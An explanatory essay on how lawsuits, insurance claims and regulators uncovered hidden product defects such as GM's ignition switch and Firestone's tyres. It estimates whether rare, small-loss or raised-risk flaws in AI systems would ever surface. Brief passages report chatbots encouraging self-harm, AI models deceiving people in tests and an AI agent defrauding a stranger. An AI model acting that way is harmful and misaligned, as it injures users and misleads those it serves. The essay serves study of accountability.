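# Finding systematic AI flaws when failures are rare or thinly spread

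## How lawsuits, insurance claims and investigations uncover hidden defects

A systematic flaw in an AI system is a fault in its design or training that recurs across its copies and users. In other industries, lawyers for injured customers, insurers that kept paying for the same sort of accident, and government inspectors have often found similar faults. They relied on harm that people could see and had a reason to pursue. AI systems may also fail in ways that are too rare, too small or too much like ordinary misfortune for anyone to pursue. How many of these failures would go unnoticed depends on how lawsuits, insurance claims and investigations work and what they require.

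### What each institution brings to light

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation, and in the United States these lawsuits can also expose hidden defects. During a stage called discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a power that customers and journalists don't have. A lawyer who suspects a bad part can therefore read what the engineers wrote to each other about it.

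Insurers have their own reason to look for faulty products during claims adjustment, which is their investigation of what caused a loss and what they should pay. Herman Brandau, a lawyer for the car insurer State Farm, testified that the company seeks compensation from the manufacturer when a product contributes to an accident (House Committee on Commerce, 2001). To do this, State Farm has to record which product failed, and enough of these records in one place can reveal a pattern that no single policyholder could see.

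A recall is a formal duty to correct or withdraw a defective product already in use. A carmaker that recalls a model in the United States must file a notice listing the events that led to its decision, including warranty claims and field reports with the dates they arrived. But many notices lack this chronology, according to *Why Civil Litigation Matters to Safety*, a commentary by Safety Research & Strategies, a firm that consults for plaintiffs' lawyers.

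Official investigations can begin without a plaintiff or a policyholder. The American car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), screens between 40,000 and 50,000 complaints a year. According to *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), the few that look serious lead to a preliminary evaluation, then an engineering analysis and, if the evidence supports it, a recall order. Congressional committees can also question executives under oath and put a company's internal papers on the public record.

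### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, an engineer at General Motors (GM), approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* reports that he signed an email to the supplier as "tired of the switch from hell". In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, a brush of the driver's knee or the weight of a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM's engineers knew about the stalling by 2004, but they did not realise that it disabled the airbags, so they treated it as a customer satisfaction issue and argued over whether a fix was worth the cost.

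DeGiorgio approved a stiffer switch in 2006 but kept the old part number. GM later hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), traced years of confusion to that decision. Accident data differed markedly before and after the 2008 model year, yet on paper the switch had never changed. John Sprague, a GM engineer who worked with the company's liability lawyers, noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether somebody had altered the switch. He was right, but DeGiorgio denied it in 2009, and the denial was enough to stall Sprague's hypothesis.

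Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, had already examined a Cobalt in which two teenage girls died in 2006. He found the ignition switch in the "accessory" position, looked up similar complaints and concluded that the switch had disabled the airbags. GM had a copy of his report in its files by 2007, but none of the engineers who investigated the switches reported seeing it before 2014.

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt lost power and hit an oncoming car. The crash first looked like a driver losing control on a wet night. Her family went to Lance Cooper, a lawyer with a small practice, only after the other driver brought a claim against them. Melton's father said his insurance company had recommended Cooper after facing him in court. Cooper fought the case mostly with one paralegal.

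According to Claims Journal, Cooper sued in June 2011 and first asked for documents on the wrong part, the Cobalt's power steering, because GM had sent the family a recall notice about it. Then the car's data recorder showed that the whole car had lost power, and Cooper found bulletins in which GM had warned its dealers about keys that turned by accident. In September 2012 he asked for GM's records on the ignition switch, including related lawsuits. GM sent more documents in January 2013, and in February the judge overruled its objections and ordered it to produce everything Cooper had requested by the end of the month. Cooper ended up with more than 32,000 pages, and his firm questioned some 30 people under oath, about a dozen of them GM engineers.

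The breakthrough in the case came when an expert for the plaintiff took apart switches from different model years and found that they differed. GM's outside lawyers called this a "bombshell". According to Valukas, GM's staff only then understood that the switch had changed, and they took another ten months to recall the car.

GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013, two months before the trial date, on confidential terms and without handing over everything Cooper had asked for. In February 2014 it recalled almost 800,000 cars. Six days later, Cooper wrote to the regulator to warn that other models had the same fault. Within another six days, GM more than doubled the recall. The total came to about 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

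Fortune (2015) reported that GM at first knew of 13 deaths. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran GM's compensation fund, eventually attributed 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch, and CNNMoney (2015) put the fund's payments at $594.5 million. The fund received 4,343 claims and paid fewer than one in ten, according to Claims Journal's *GM Issued Less Than $600M in Settlements for Defective Ignition Switch Suits* (2015). Even so, the known death toll rose almost tenfold once GM had admitted the defect and offered compensation. Many of the families had presumably thought the crash was an ordinary accident, as people first thought of Melton's.

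It seems fair to credit the lawsuit with at least the timing of GM's recall. Cooper and Sean Kane, a safety analyst who consulted on the case, are both sure that GM would not have recalled the cars without it, though neither is a neutral witness. By 2011 GM's staff knew that airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be the reason, so GM might eventually have recalled the cars anyway. But two more years passed without progress, and part of the pressure on GM in 2011 came from litigation, since its outside lawyers had warned that juries might punish the delay. The regulator was not about to step in, because GM's filing on Melton's death had listed the component involved as "Unknown", according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*.

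### The Firestone tyres

An insurer spotted a defect in Firestone tyres two years before the recall but could not get anyone to act on it. On 9 August 2000 Firestone, the American arm of Bridgestone, recalled 14.4 million tyres, about 6.5 million of them still in use. The tread could peel off while the vehicle was moving, and tall vehicles such as the Ford Explorer were then liable to roll over. Rothberg and colleagues wrote that NHTSA had received reports of 148 deaths by January 2001.

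Samuel Boyden was a researcher at State Farm, which insured one in five American cars. When claims staff noticed something odd, they called head office to ask whether a recall or investigation was already under way, and Boyden's office logged the calls. It received one call about tread separation on a Firestone ATX tyre in June 1998 and three more in July. Boyden searched the older records and found more cases, bringing the total to 21. Fourteen involved Ford Explorers, and two people had died. He told the House Committee on Commerce that he spoke to NHTSA on 22 July 1998 and followed up with an email.

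He got no reply about the tyres. He phoned about them again in the summer of 1999, with ten more cases, and in December, with about 35 more. The agency asked him for data in April 2000. By then KHOU, a Houston television station, had broadcast a report on the tyres, and worried owners had begun to ring the agency. It opened a formal investigation on 2 May.

NHTSA's own records help explain why it did not act. Firestone sold roughly 47 million of these tyres between 1991 and 1999, and the agency recorded 46 complaints about them in that time, or about one for every million tyres. State Farm insured only a fifth of the country's cars and its staff reported cases by phone voluntarily, yet it had passed on 66 cases by the end of 1999. Boyden testified that few drivers knew they could complain to the regulator. State Farm had also removed policyholders' names and vehicle numbers before sharing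 its cases, and he doubted that the agency had put them into its public database. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, did not accept these explanations. He pointed out that NHTSA often opened investigations on as few as two complaints, and called 21 from one insurer "almost astronomical".

Boyden said he had reported only a trend in claims and could not tell whether the tyre was defective. Insurers' files are useful for counting claims like these but are poor evidence of what went wrong.

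Firestone had the best data. Claims against the company went from 16 in 1992 to a total of about 1,800 by September 2000. A plant in Decatur, Illinois, had made 17 to 18 per cent of the tyres in question, but its tyres accounted for 57 per cent of the tread separations in 1999. Billy Tauzin, the congressman who chaired the hearing, said that Firestone had shared none of this data with the regulator and that the regulator had apparently never asked for it.

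Ford was a defendant in about 50 lawsuits over rollovers and blown tyres in ten years, yet it said it had seen no trend. Its chief executive, Jacques Nasser, testified that the occasional legal case gave the company nothing it could analyse. He said Ford "cracked the code" once it had obtained Firestone's claims and sorted them by month, factory, tyre and vehicle. Nasser had every reason to shift the blame, and Ditlow told the committee that Ford's own records held some 1,100 complaints of tyre failure. But the difficulty Nasser described is real. A lawsuit examines one accident in detail, and fifty lawsuits handled by different lawyers don't produce a single set of data that can be searched for a pattern. Sprague had the opposite problem in the GM case, where he could see the pattern in the numbers but lacked one fact about one component.

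### Why lawsuits reach what regulators miss

Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argued that a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to make a product safer when its manufacturer conceals the information anyone would need to judge it. Most lawyers and most of the public believe that regulators are better than courts at keeping products safe, but regulators can hardly request documents about a danger that only the manufacturer knows about. Wagner calls information that a company holds and a regulator struggles to obtain "stubborn information". Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, illustrate it with the chemical company DuPont, which for decades released a toxic compound called C8 while making Teflon and told neither the public nor the authorities. A farmer who lived beside one of its plants sued, the suit brought out internal documents, and the Environmental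 Protection Agency eventually moved to regulate C8, which it had not regulated before.

Elizabeth Chamblee Burch and Alexandra Lahav took the idea further in *Information for the Common Good in Mass Torts* (2021), arguing that lawsuits over mass harms transfer information as well as money. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, adds that disclosure may improve safety more than the damages do. The Melton case is one of Burch and Lahav's examples. Another is the litigation over opioid painkillers, which forced the release of a confidential government database that let researchers and journalists work out which companies had shipped the most pills to the worst-hit places. Burch and Lahav call such information a "common good", a deliberate pun, because it is useful to everyone and is also a good that a plaintiff can sell, since a defendant will pay extra for a sealed settlement.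 Trials would make the evidence public, but they have become very rare. American federal courts closed 311,520 civil cases in the year to September 2019 and held 2,228 trials, or 0.7 per cent.

How much a lawsuit reveals also depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. Under strict liability, the plaintiff only has to show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Under negligence, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant was careless, which raises questions about what the company knew and when, whether it could have prevented the harm, and how its conduct compared with its peers'. Jacob and Shapira argue that negligence cases therefore reveal far more, from the start of discovery, because a defendant cannot easily dismiss its internal emails as irrelevant when the dispute is about what it knew. Their strongest evidence is that doctors' organisations in several countries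 lobbied for strict liability in malpractice cases, a rule under which doctors would lose more often but nobody would scrutinise their conduct.

Although American product liability law is called strict, claims about a bad design or a missing warning depend largely on whether the maker behaved reasonably, and claims for punitive damages depend on what it knew. Cooper's complaint accused GM of negligence in designing and testing the Cobalt.

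Jacob and Shapira apply the argument to self-driving cars. They prefer negligence to the strict liability that many commentators want for such a new technology, because each crash would then produce an account of whether a better design would have avoided it. They acknowledge that more people bring claims under strict liability, since claims are easier to win, so it may be as good as negligence or better for noticing that one product attracts an unusual number of claims. For AI this looks like a serious concession. Negligence suits are the better tool once somebody suspects a flaw, but State Farm's discovery began with a count of claims, and negligence would make such a count smaller by discouraging claims.

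### What both cases needed, and three kinds of flaw without it

Both discoveries started from an obvious injury. In both, the wreckage contained evidence of which product to suspect, either a key in the wrong position or a tyre without its tread. Someone also had the job of following up the connection. Cooper had a client, and State Farm's staff rang head office because the company wanted to recover its money from whoever was at fault. Even so, the process was slow. GM's engineers had known about the stalling for ten years before the recall, and Firestone had been receiving claims for eight.

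AI systems can do harm when one or more of these conditions is missing. One example is a rare severe flaw, which is a systematic flaw that seriously harms very few users. A medical chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose for one uncommon pair of drugs and injure five people in a year, each in a different hospital. The injuries would be obvious, but each doctor would see only one injured patient and, unlike Boyden, would have no second or third case to compare.

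A small-loss flaw harms a very large number of users, each only slightly. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent pays out fifty cents too little each time. (The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the model to use with customers; the developer is the company that built the model.) After ten million refunds, customers have lost five million dollars in total. None of them has lost enough to call a lawyer, and most will not have noticed.

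A raised-risk flaw makes an already common harm slightly more common, so nobody can attribute any single case to it. A companion chatbot might have a million users, of whom 80,000 would become depressed in a given year anyway, and its habit of agreeing with everything they say might raise that number to 82,000. The toll of 2,000 extra cases would be far larger than that of the ignition switch or the tyres, but a lawyer acting for any one of the 82,000 could not show that the chatbot had caused that client's illness.

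## Estimating whether anyone would notice a rare or thinly spread flaw

A rough calculation can show in advance whether anyone is likely to notice a flaw. The example here is an invented AI assistant with 100 million users, which is assumed to have each of the three kinds of flaw in turn. Its rates and percentages are guesses, which readers can replace with better ones.

### From an injury to a lawsuit

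Suppose a rare severe flaw seriously injures one in every 10 million users a year, or 10 people among 100 million users. Before one of these injuries becomes a lawsuit, the victim has to recognise the harm, hold someone else responsible for it and confront that person or company. *The antecedents of disputes* (Kritzer, 2011) calls these steps the recognition, attribution and confrontation barriers. They are better known as "naming, blaming, claiming", from *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), which argued that only a tiny fraction of the events that could lead to a lawsuit actually do.

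Say that victims or their doctors recognise 30 per cent of the injuries as harm and not as a turn in an illness. That leaves three a year. If they trace 20 per cent of those to the assistant, 0.6 remain, and if 30 per cent of those lead to a suit, the expected number is:

100,000,000 users × 1/10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.18 suits a year

This works out at one suit every five to six years, though suits would arrive irregularly. If they are independent, the chance of seeing none in a given period is e^(−m), where m is the number expected in that period and e is about 2.718. The chance of no suits is 84 per cent over one year and 17 per cent over ten. A single suit might not reveal much either, because it would look like an isolated accident. Boyden had 21 cases when he first told the regulator about Firestone's tyres. The chance of two or more suits against the assistant within five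 years is 23 per cent.

In this example 1.8 per cent of injuries end in a lawsuit, which is close to the rate Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) found for medical malpractice. They matched the records of about 31,000 patients in New York State hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims. Negligent care had injured 280 of the patients, and eight of those had filed a claim, a weighted rate of 1.53 per cent. With so few claims, the true rate could be anything up to 3.2 per cent. People harmed by a chatbot's advice may be even less likely to sue, because the patients knew which hospital had treated them, while someone who took the advice weeks before falling ill might never think of it.

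In surveys, people appear much more likely to act. Kritzer cites an English survey in which only one person in twenty with a non-trivial legal problem did nothing about it. But surveys can cover only problems that people have noticed, and there has been little research on how people decide whom to blame. The 20 per cent guess for tracing is therefore the least reliable of the three.

The kind of problem also matters more than the victim's income or education. Injured people are most likely to claim after a road accident and least likely after an injury at home, where many people use an AI assistant. Lawyers also have reason to prefer cases where the fault is obvious, such as when a surgeon leaves an object inside a patient. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* suggests that paid claims probably over-represent such cases. A chatbot's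 wrong advice about a dose is harder to prove if the patient was already ill and nobody kept the conversation.

### How many users someone would have to watch

Instead of waiting for a lawsuit, an observer could watch users directly. If the flaw injures a proportion p of users each year, the chance that none of n users is injured in a year is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury, this has to fall to 5 per cent, which happens when np is about 3. The observer therefore needs to watch about 3/p users for a year. Here p is one in 10 million, so that means about 30 million users. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least two injuries takes about 47 million.

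This is the rule of three, and it also works in reverse. Someone who has watched n users and seen no injury can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A year-long trial with 3,000 users and no injuries therefore can't rule out a rate of close to one in a thousand, which would mean nearly 100,000 injuries a year among the assistant's users.

The rule assumes that the observer recognises every injury and traces it to the assistant. With the guesses above, only 6 per cent of injuries (30 per cent × 20 per cent) meet both conditions, so the observer would need 500 million users, five times as many as the assistant has. But the rule applies only to people who wait for injuries to turn up. A tester who already suspects a particular pair of drugs can ask the assistant about it.

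### Two dollars from every user

Now suppose the assistant has a flaw that costs each user $2 a year, or $200 million in all. If 30 per cent of users noticed the loss and 20 per cent of those traced it to the assistant, six million people would know about the flaw. None of them would gain by suing alone, so the last percentage in the calculation falls to zero, and the result is zero however many users know. Kritzer reports a milder form of this tendency among injured Americans. Those who thought their injury extremely serious were six times as likely to take action as those who thought it not at all serious.

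Far fewer than 30 per cent of users would probably notice a loss of $2. But even if only one in 10,000 did, and a fifth of those traced it, 2,000 people would know. By comparison, the American car-safety regulator had only 46 complaints about Firestone's tyres in nine years. So a small-loss flaw could well surface through complaints or a class action, which pools many small claims into one suit, if users can check what they should have paid or received. If they can't, the number who notice may be zero.

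### When the harm is already common

A raised-risk flaw does the most damage in this example and leaves the least evidence in any one case. Suppose that without the flaw, 1 per cent of the assistant's users, or a million people, would suffer some harm, such as depression, in a given year. If the flaw raises this background rate to 1.05 per cent, there are 50,000 extra cases.

Whether a particular user can blame the assistant depends on the relative risk, or RR, which is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it. Here it is 1.05. For every 100 cases that would have happened anyway, there are 100 × RR cases in all, of which 100 × (RR − 1) are extra. The chance that a case picked at random is one of the extra ones is therefore:

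(RR − 1) / RR = 0.05 / 1.05 = 4.8 per cent

For the companion chatbot that raised cases of depression from 80,000 to 82,000, the probability that it caused any given case is 2.4 per cent. This comes from the formula (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and the formula gives more than one half only when the product more than doubles the risk. Smoking easily passes this test. *Epidemiological evidence in law* (Broadbent, 2015) gives the example of smokers who are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, for whom the formula gives 95 per cent.

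Broadbent points out that the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation. Smoking may help to cause a cancer in someone whose genes would have caused one anyway, and that case doesn't count as extra. The formula also misses some harms that arrive early. If the assistant made some users depressed in March who would otherwise have become depressed in October, the year's total would not change. Courts treat an exposure as a cause even if it only brought the harm forward, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, which calls confusing the extra share with the probability of causation a common fallacy.

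A relative risk of 1.05 is therefore too small to show, on its own, that the assistant was probably responsible in any one case, though it doesn't rule out that it was. The user needs other evidence, which a record of the conversations might supply.

The formula also assumes that the person is typical of the group, and an average over 100 million users can hide a much stronger effect in a small fraction of them. Suppose all 50,000 extra cases occur among the one million people who talk to the assistant for hours every day. About 10,000 of them would have become depressed anyway, so the group has 60,000 cases. Its relative risk is 6, and the chance that the assistant caused a given case is at least 83 per cent. Identifying that group would therefore let a lawyer take to court a harm that nobody could otherwise attribute to the assistant.

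### Copies share their faults

If human advisers served the same 100 million people, there would be many thousands of them, and they would make different mistakes. An adviser who had learned the wrong dose for a pair of drugs would harm more clients than other advisers did, and a colleague might notice. Copies of one AI model all have the same fault. Ford found its pattern by sorting tyres by factory, and the expert in the Melton case compared switches from different model years, but when an assistant runs the same version everywhere, there are no different versions to compare. The one advantage is that a single confirmed case is evidence about every copy.

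Asking another company's model for a second opinion is of limited help, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

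This also makes it risky to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

Newer models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Some shared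 errors are dangerous. The test set *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) includes a picture of camphor cubes, which are poisonous, with the question "Can I eat this?" in Tamil. All three leading models in the test mistook the cubes for sugar.

People share errors too, though perhaps fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, one of them the rather old GPT-4o, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But in a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when independent failures would have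 produced about 115. Despite these shared failures, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

It is less clear that better models will keep growing more alike in their mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, although programs from the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on what they are compared with, since many models get the same hard questions wrong.

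The reason two assistants agree makes little difference to someone trying to notice a flaw. A doctor who checks a dose with a rival assistant and gets the same wrong answer loses a chance to recognise the harm. And if two assistants raise the risk of depression equally, comparing their users gives a relative risk of 1.

### What institutions can change, and how far the guesses matter

Each institution that might reveal a flaw affects a different part of the calculation. The percentages in the table are again illustrative.

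| Institution | What it tries to raise | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who charge only if they win | Share of traced injuries that lead to a suit | Going from 30 to 60 per cent gives 0.36 suits a year |
| Schemes that collect reports of harm from doctors and users | Shares recognised and traced | If doctors routinely asked about AI use and tracing rose from 20 to 60 per cent, there would be 1.8 traced injuries a year and 0.54 suits |
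| Insurers' claims files | Share traced, by putting similar cases side by side | An insurer with a fifth of the victims would see two of the ten injuries a year |
| Class actions | The gain from suing over a small loss | One claim for up to $200 million replaces claims for $2 |
| Active surveillance, a search of records covering a whole population of users | Number of users under observation | It could reveal the 50,000 extra cases, given an accurate background rate |
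| Discovery and official investigations | Certainty about the cause | None until someone suspects the assistant |

These inputs can be hard to change. Kritzer describes how England let lawyers work on a no-win, no-pay basis from 1995 and made the terms more generous in 1999, yet injury claims showed no clear rise between 2000 and 2006. Road-accident claims then grew by 47 per cent in four years, apparently because claims companies had begun advertising heavily, but claims over medical care and work did not grow in the same way. The growth was in cases where victims can most easily tell who hurt them, so it offers little help with a flaw that is hard to trace.

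The estimate multiplies its inputs together, so errors in them multiply too. If each of the three percentages for the rare severe flaw is half of what was assumed, a suit comes once in 44 years, and if each is double, one comes about every eight months. The errors probably run in the same direction, because an injury that is hard to recognise tends to be hard to trace as well, so they are unlikely to offset each other. The injury rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the number of suits by the same factor.

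The results for the other two flaws are more robust. Nobody sues alone over $2, however many people notice the loss. The extra risk of depression would have to be more than 20 times larger for the formula to put a typical user's chance of having been harmed by the assistant above 50%.

Data could replace some of the guesses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with American users who had sought support. It starts from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, assumes that other chatbots were similar, and arrives at about 4 million such conversations in 2025. It found three individual cases for that year in one large database of news reports on AI incidents. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, since most of the 4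 million conversations presumably did not end in an injury, but they show how little of a chatbot's bad behaviour becomes a public case.

Mengesha and colleagues also warn that a count of incidents depends on how much people use a product and how readily they report harm, as well as on how dangerous the product is. By their estimate, harmful responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60 per cent to about a third, but someone who counted only cases in the news would have thought that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

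## Testing whether courts and insurers still work for AI harms

The estimate of one suit every five to six years assumed that victims who blamed the assistant and wanted to sue would be able to. In the United States, people who have lost a little money, or suffered distress without a physical injury, often can't. But the legal obstacles don't stop every kind of case. Many families have sued the makers of chatbots since 2024, and on 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

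### Why small losses rarely reach a judge

AT&T sold Vincent and Liza Concepcion a phone service that came with free phones, then charged them $30.22 in sales tax. They sued on behalf of everyone who had paid the same charge. But their contract required customers to use arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, and to bring their claims one at a time. Few customers will pursue such a small claim alone. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had written in an earlier case that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". In 2011 the Supreme Court enforced the clause, and since then companies have been able to rule out most class actions by their own customers with a paragraph in the terms of service.

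Such a clause would split the $200 million claim against the imaginary assistant back into 100 million separate claims of $2 each. Arbitration is also usually confidential, so a customer who won would leave no public record for later customers to find.

Even opponents of litigation accept that these limits matter. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an essay from the free-market think tank R Street, lists arbitration, class certification rules and standing (the right to bring a case) among the reasons why people with diffuse AI harms may find no remedy in court.

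To certify a class seeking damages, a judge must find that the questions its members share outweigh the ones that differ between them. Customers suing over a refund agent that underpays everyone by fifty cents should pass this test, but users suing over a companion chatbot that flatters each of them in a different conversation probably would not.

Standing requires a concrete harm. The credit bureau TransUnion used software that compared only first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it marked thousands of innocent people as possible matches. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party could recover damages for the false alerts. The case exposed a systematic flaw in the software, but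 only because Ramirez had suffered a loss he could see and asked why.

Some claims over money do reach a court or tribunal. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge refused to send a proposed class action by ChatGPT users to arbitration but threw out their antitrust claim. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) describes how Air Canada tried to disown a discount its chatbot had promised a customer by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars. He had kept a screenshot of the promise and could compare it with what the airline paid him, whereas the refund agent's customers have nothing to compare.

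### Lost money and distress

Claims for larger losses can fail for another reason. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Outside a few special relationships, nobody has a duty to avoid carelessly causing someone a purely financial loss. In *Ultramares*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit. It could not recover for the accountants' negligence because it had no contract or other special relationship with them. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a developer would be in the same position as the accountants if its AI sales agent defrauded a stranger.

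The law is about as strict on claims for emotional distress. A New Jersey court held in 2011 that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who were upset at having eaten its meat. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot drew a child into sexual conversations, the child might have no negligence claim against the developer, however severe the distress. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black hole".

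They matter less for claims against a deployer. Customers short-changed by a retailer's AI agent have a contract with the retailer and can sue under it. But the retailer sees only its own refunds, while the developer may have supplied the same agent to a hundred shops. The rule on financial loss therefore gives the most protection to the developer, the company best placed to notice that the error recurs.

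Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. A 2023 New York decision offers some support. The court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who committed the fraud, because the bank knew or should have known of the risk. Similarly, AI developers have already seen models deceive people in tests.

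The proposed duty is narrow because a broader one, covering distress of any kind, could make developers liable for retiring a model that users had grown fond of, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a narrow duty would miss many flaws that cause small losses. For example, an AI agent that rounds refunds down by mistake is no more committing fraud than a clerk who does the same.

Lior thinks existing doctrine can already handle harm done by AI agents. Employers are liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, and Lior would treat whoever has most control over an AI agent as its employer. Employers are not liable when an employee is on a private errand, but Lior argues that AI agents have no private errands because people create them to carry out tasks. Ramakrishnan disagrees, giving the example of an agent sent to buy party supplies that defrauds somebody in an unrelated exchange.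 Treating the fraud as part of the agent's job would stretch the doctrine a long way.

Treating the model as an employee can also hide a fault in the system around it. Suppose a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts to one model. A week later, a second model from the same company, with no memory of that conversation, tells the user which nearby buildings are tall. It would be hard to call either model careless. Ramakrishnan would ask instead whether the developer should have connected the two conversations.

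### Proving the cause

A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and a flaw that only raises the risk of harm usually falls far short of that standard. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must also show that the careless act itself caused the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, points out that this could be hard. A family might prove that a developer did too little testing and still lose because nobody can show that more testing would have prevented the death.

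Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule when it would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. If a company failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In a 1962 case, a sailor went overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the appeal court made the shipowner pay in full.

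Courts could help in a similar way with proof of carelessness. Under Ramakrishnan's "malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who showed that a chatbot had encouraged a suicide could go before a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. Families would not need to find an expert witness, which may be difficult when so many experts used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to their models. One drawback, which Ramakrishnan acknowledges, is that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate how the company behaved. That kind of investigation exposed the ignition switch defect.

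Lior proposes market-share liability for cases where the cause of harm is uncertain. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1980 for a drug called DES. Doctors had prescribed it to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. The daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its sales. Lior thinks the rule would suit AI because a few companies dominate the market with similar models. Courts have been reluctant to extend it beyond DES, partly because they expect the products to be interchangeable. AI models are not identical, though they share many of their errors.

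The doctrine also solves a different problem from the one a raised-risk flaw creates. The DES daughters had a cancer that was otherwise very rare in young women, so they could be fairly sure that the drug had caused it, but they did not know which company had made the pills. A depressed chatbot user knows which company made the chatbot but can't tell whether it caused the depression.

Relaxing the rule on causation would make the developer pay too much. With a relative risk of 1.05, compensating every depressed user would mean paying for 21 cases for each one the developer had added. A court could instead award each user 4.8 per cent of their loss, much as some courts compensate patients whose doctors reduced their chance of recovery. But someone would have to measure the relative risk first, so the flaw would have to be discovered before the lawsuit.

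### The suits so far

Most of the prominent private suits over chatbots concern deaths or serious injuries. In one of the first, *Garcia*, a mother sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in Florida after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury heard the evidence.

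The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. Ramakrishnan found similar allegations of rushed testing in many later complaints, and takes them as a sign that plaintiffs will look for evidence of carelessness anyway, since it can increase the damages. But the Washington Post had already reported the one-week test in July 2024, so discovery did not uncover it.

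*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California by October 2026. They then filed four more in one day. The California courts have combined many of these cases into a single proceeding, which may overcome the difficulty of learning anything from scattered lawsuits that Ford's Jacques Nasser described.

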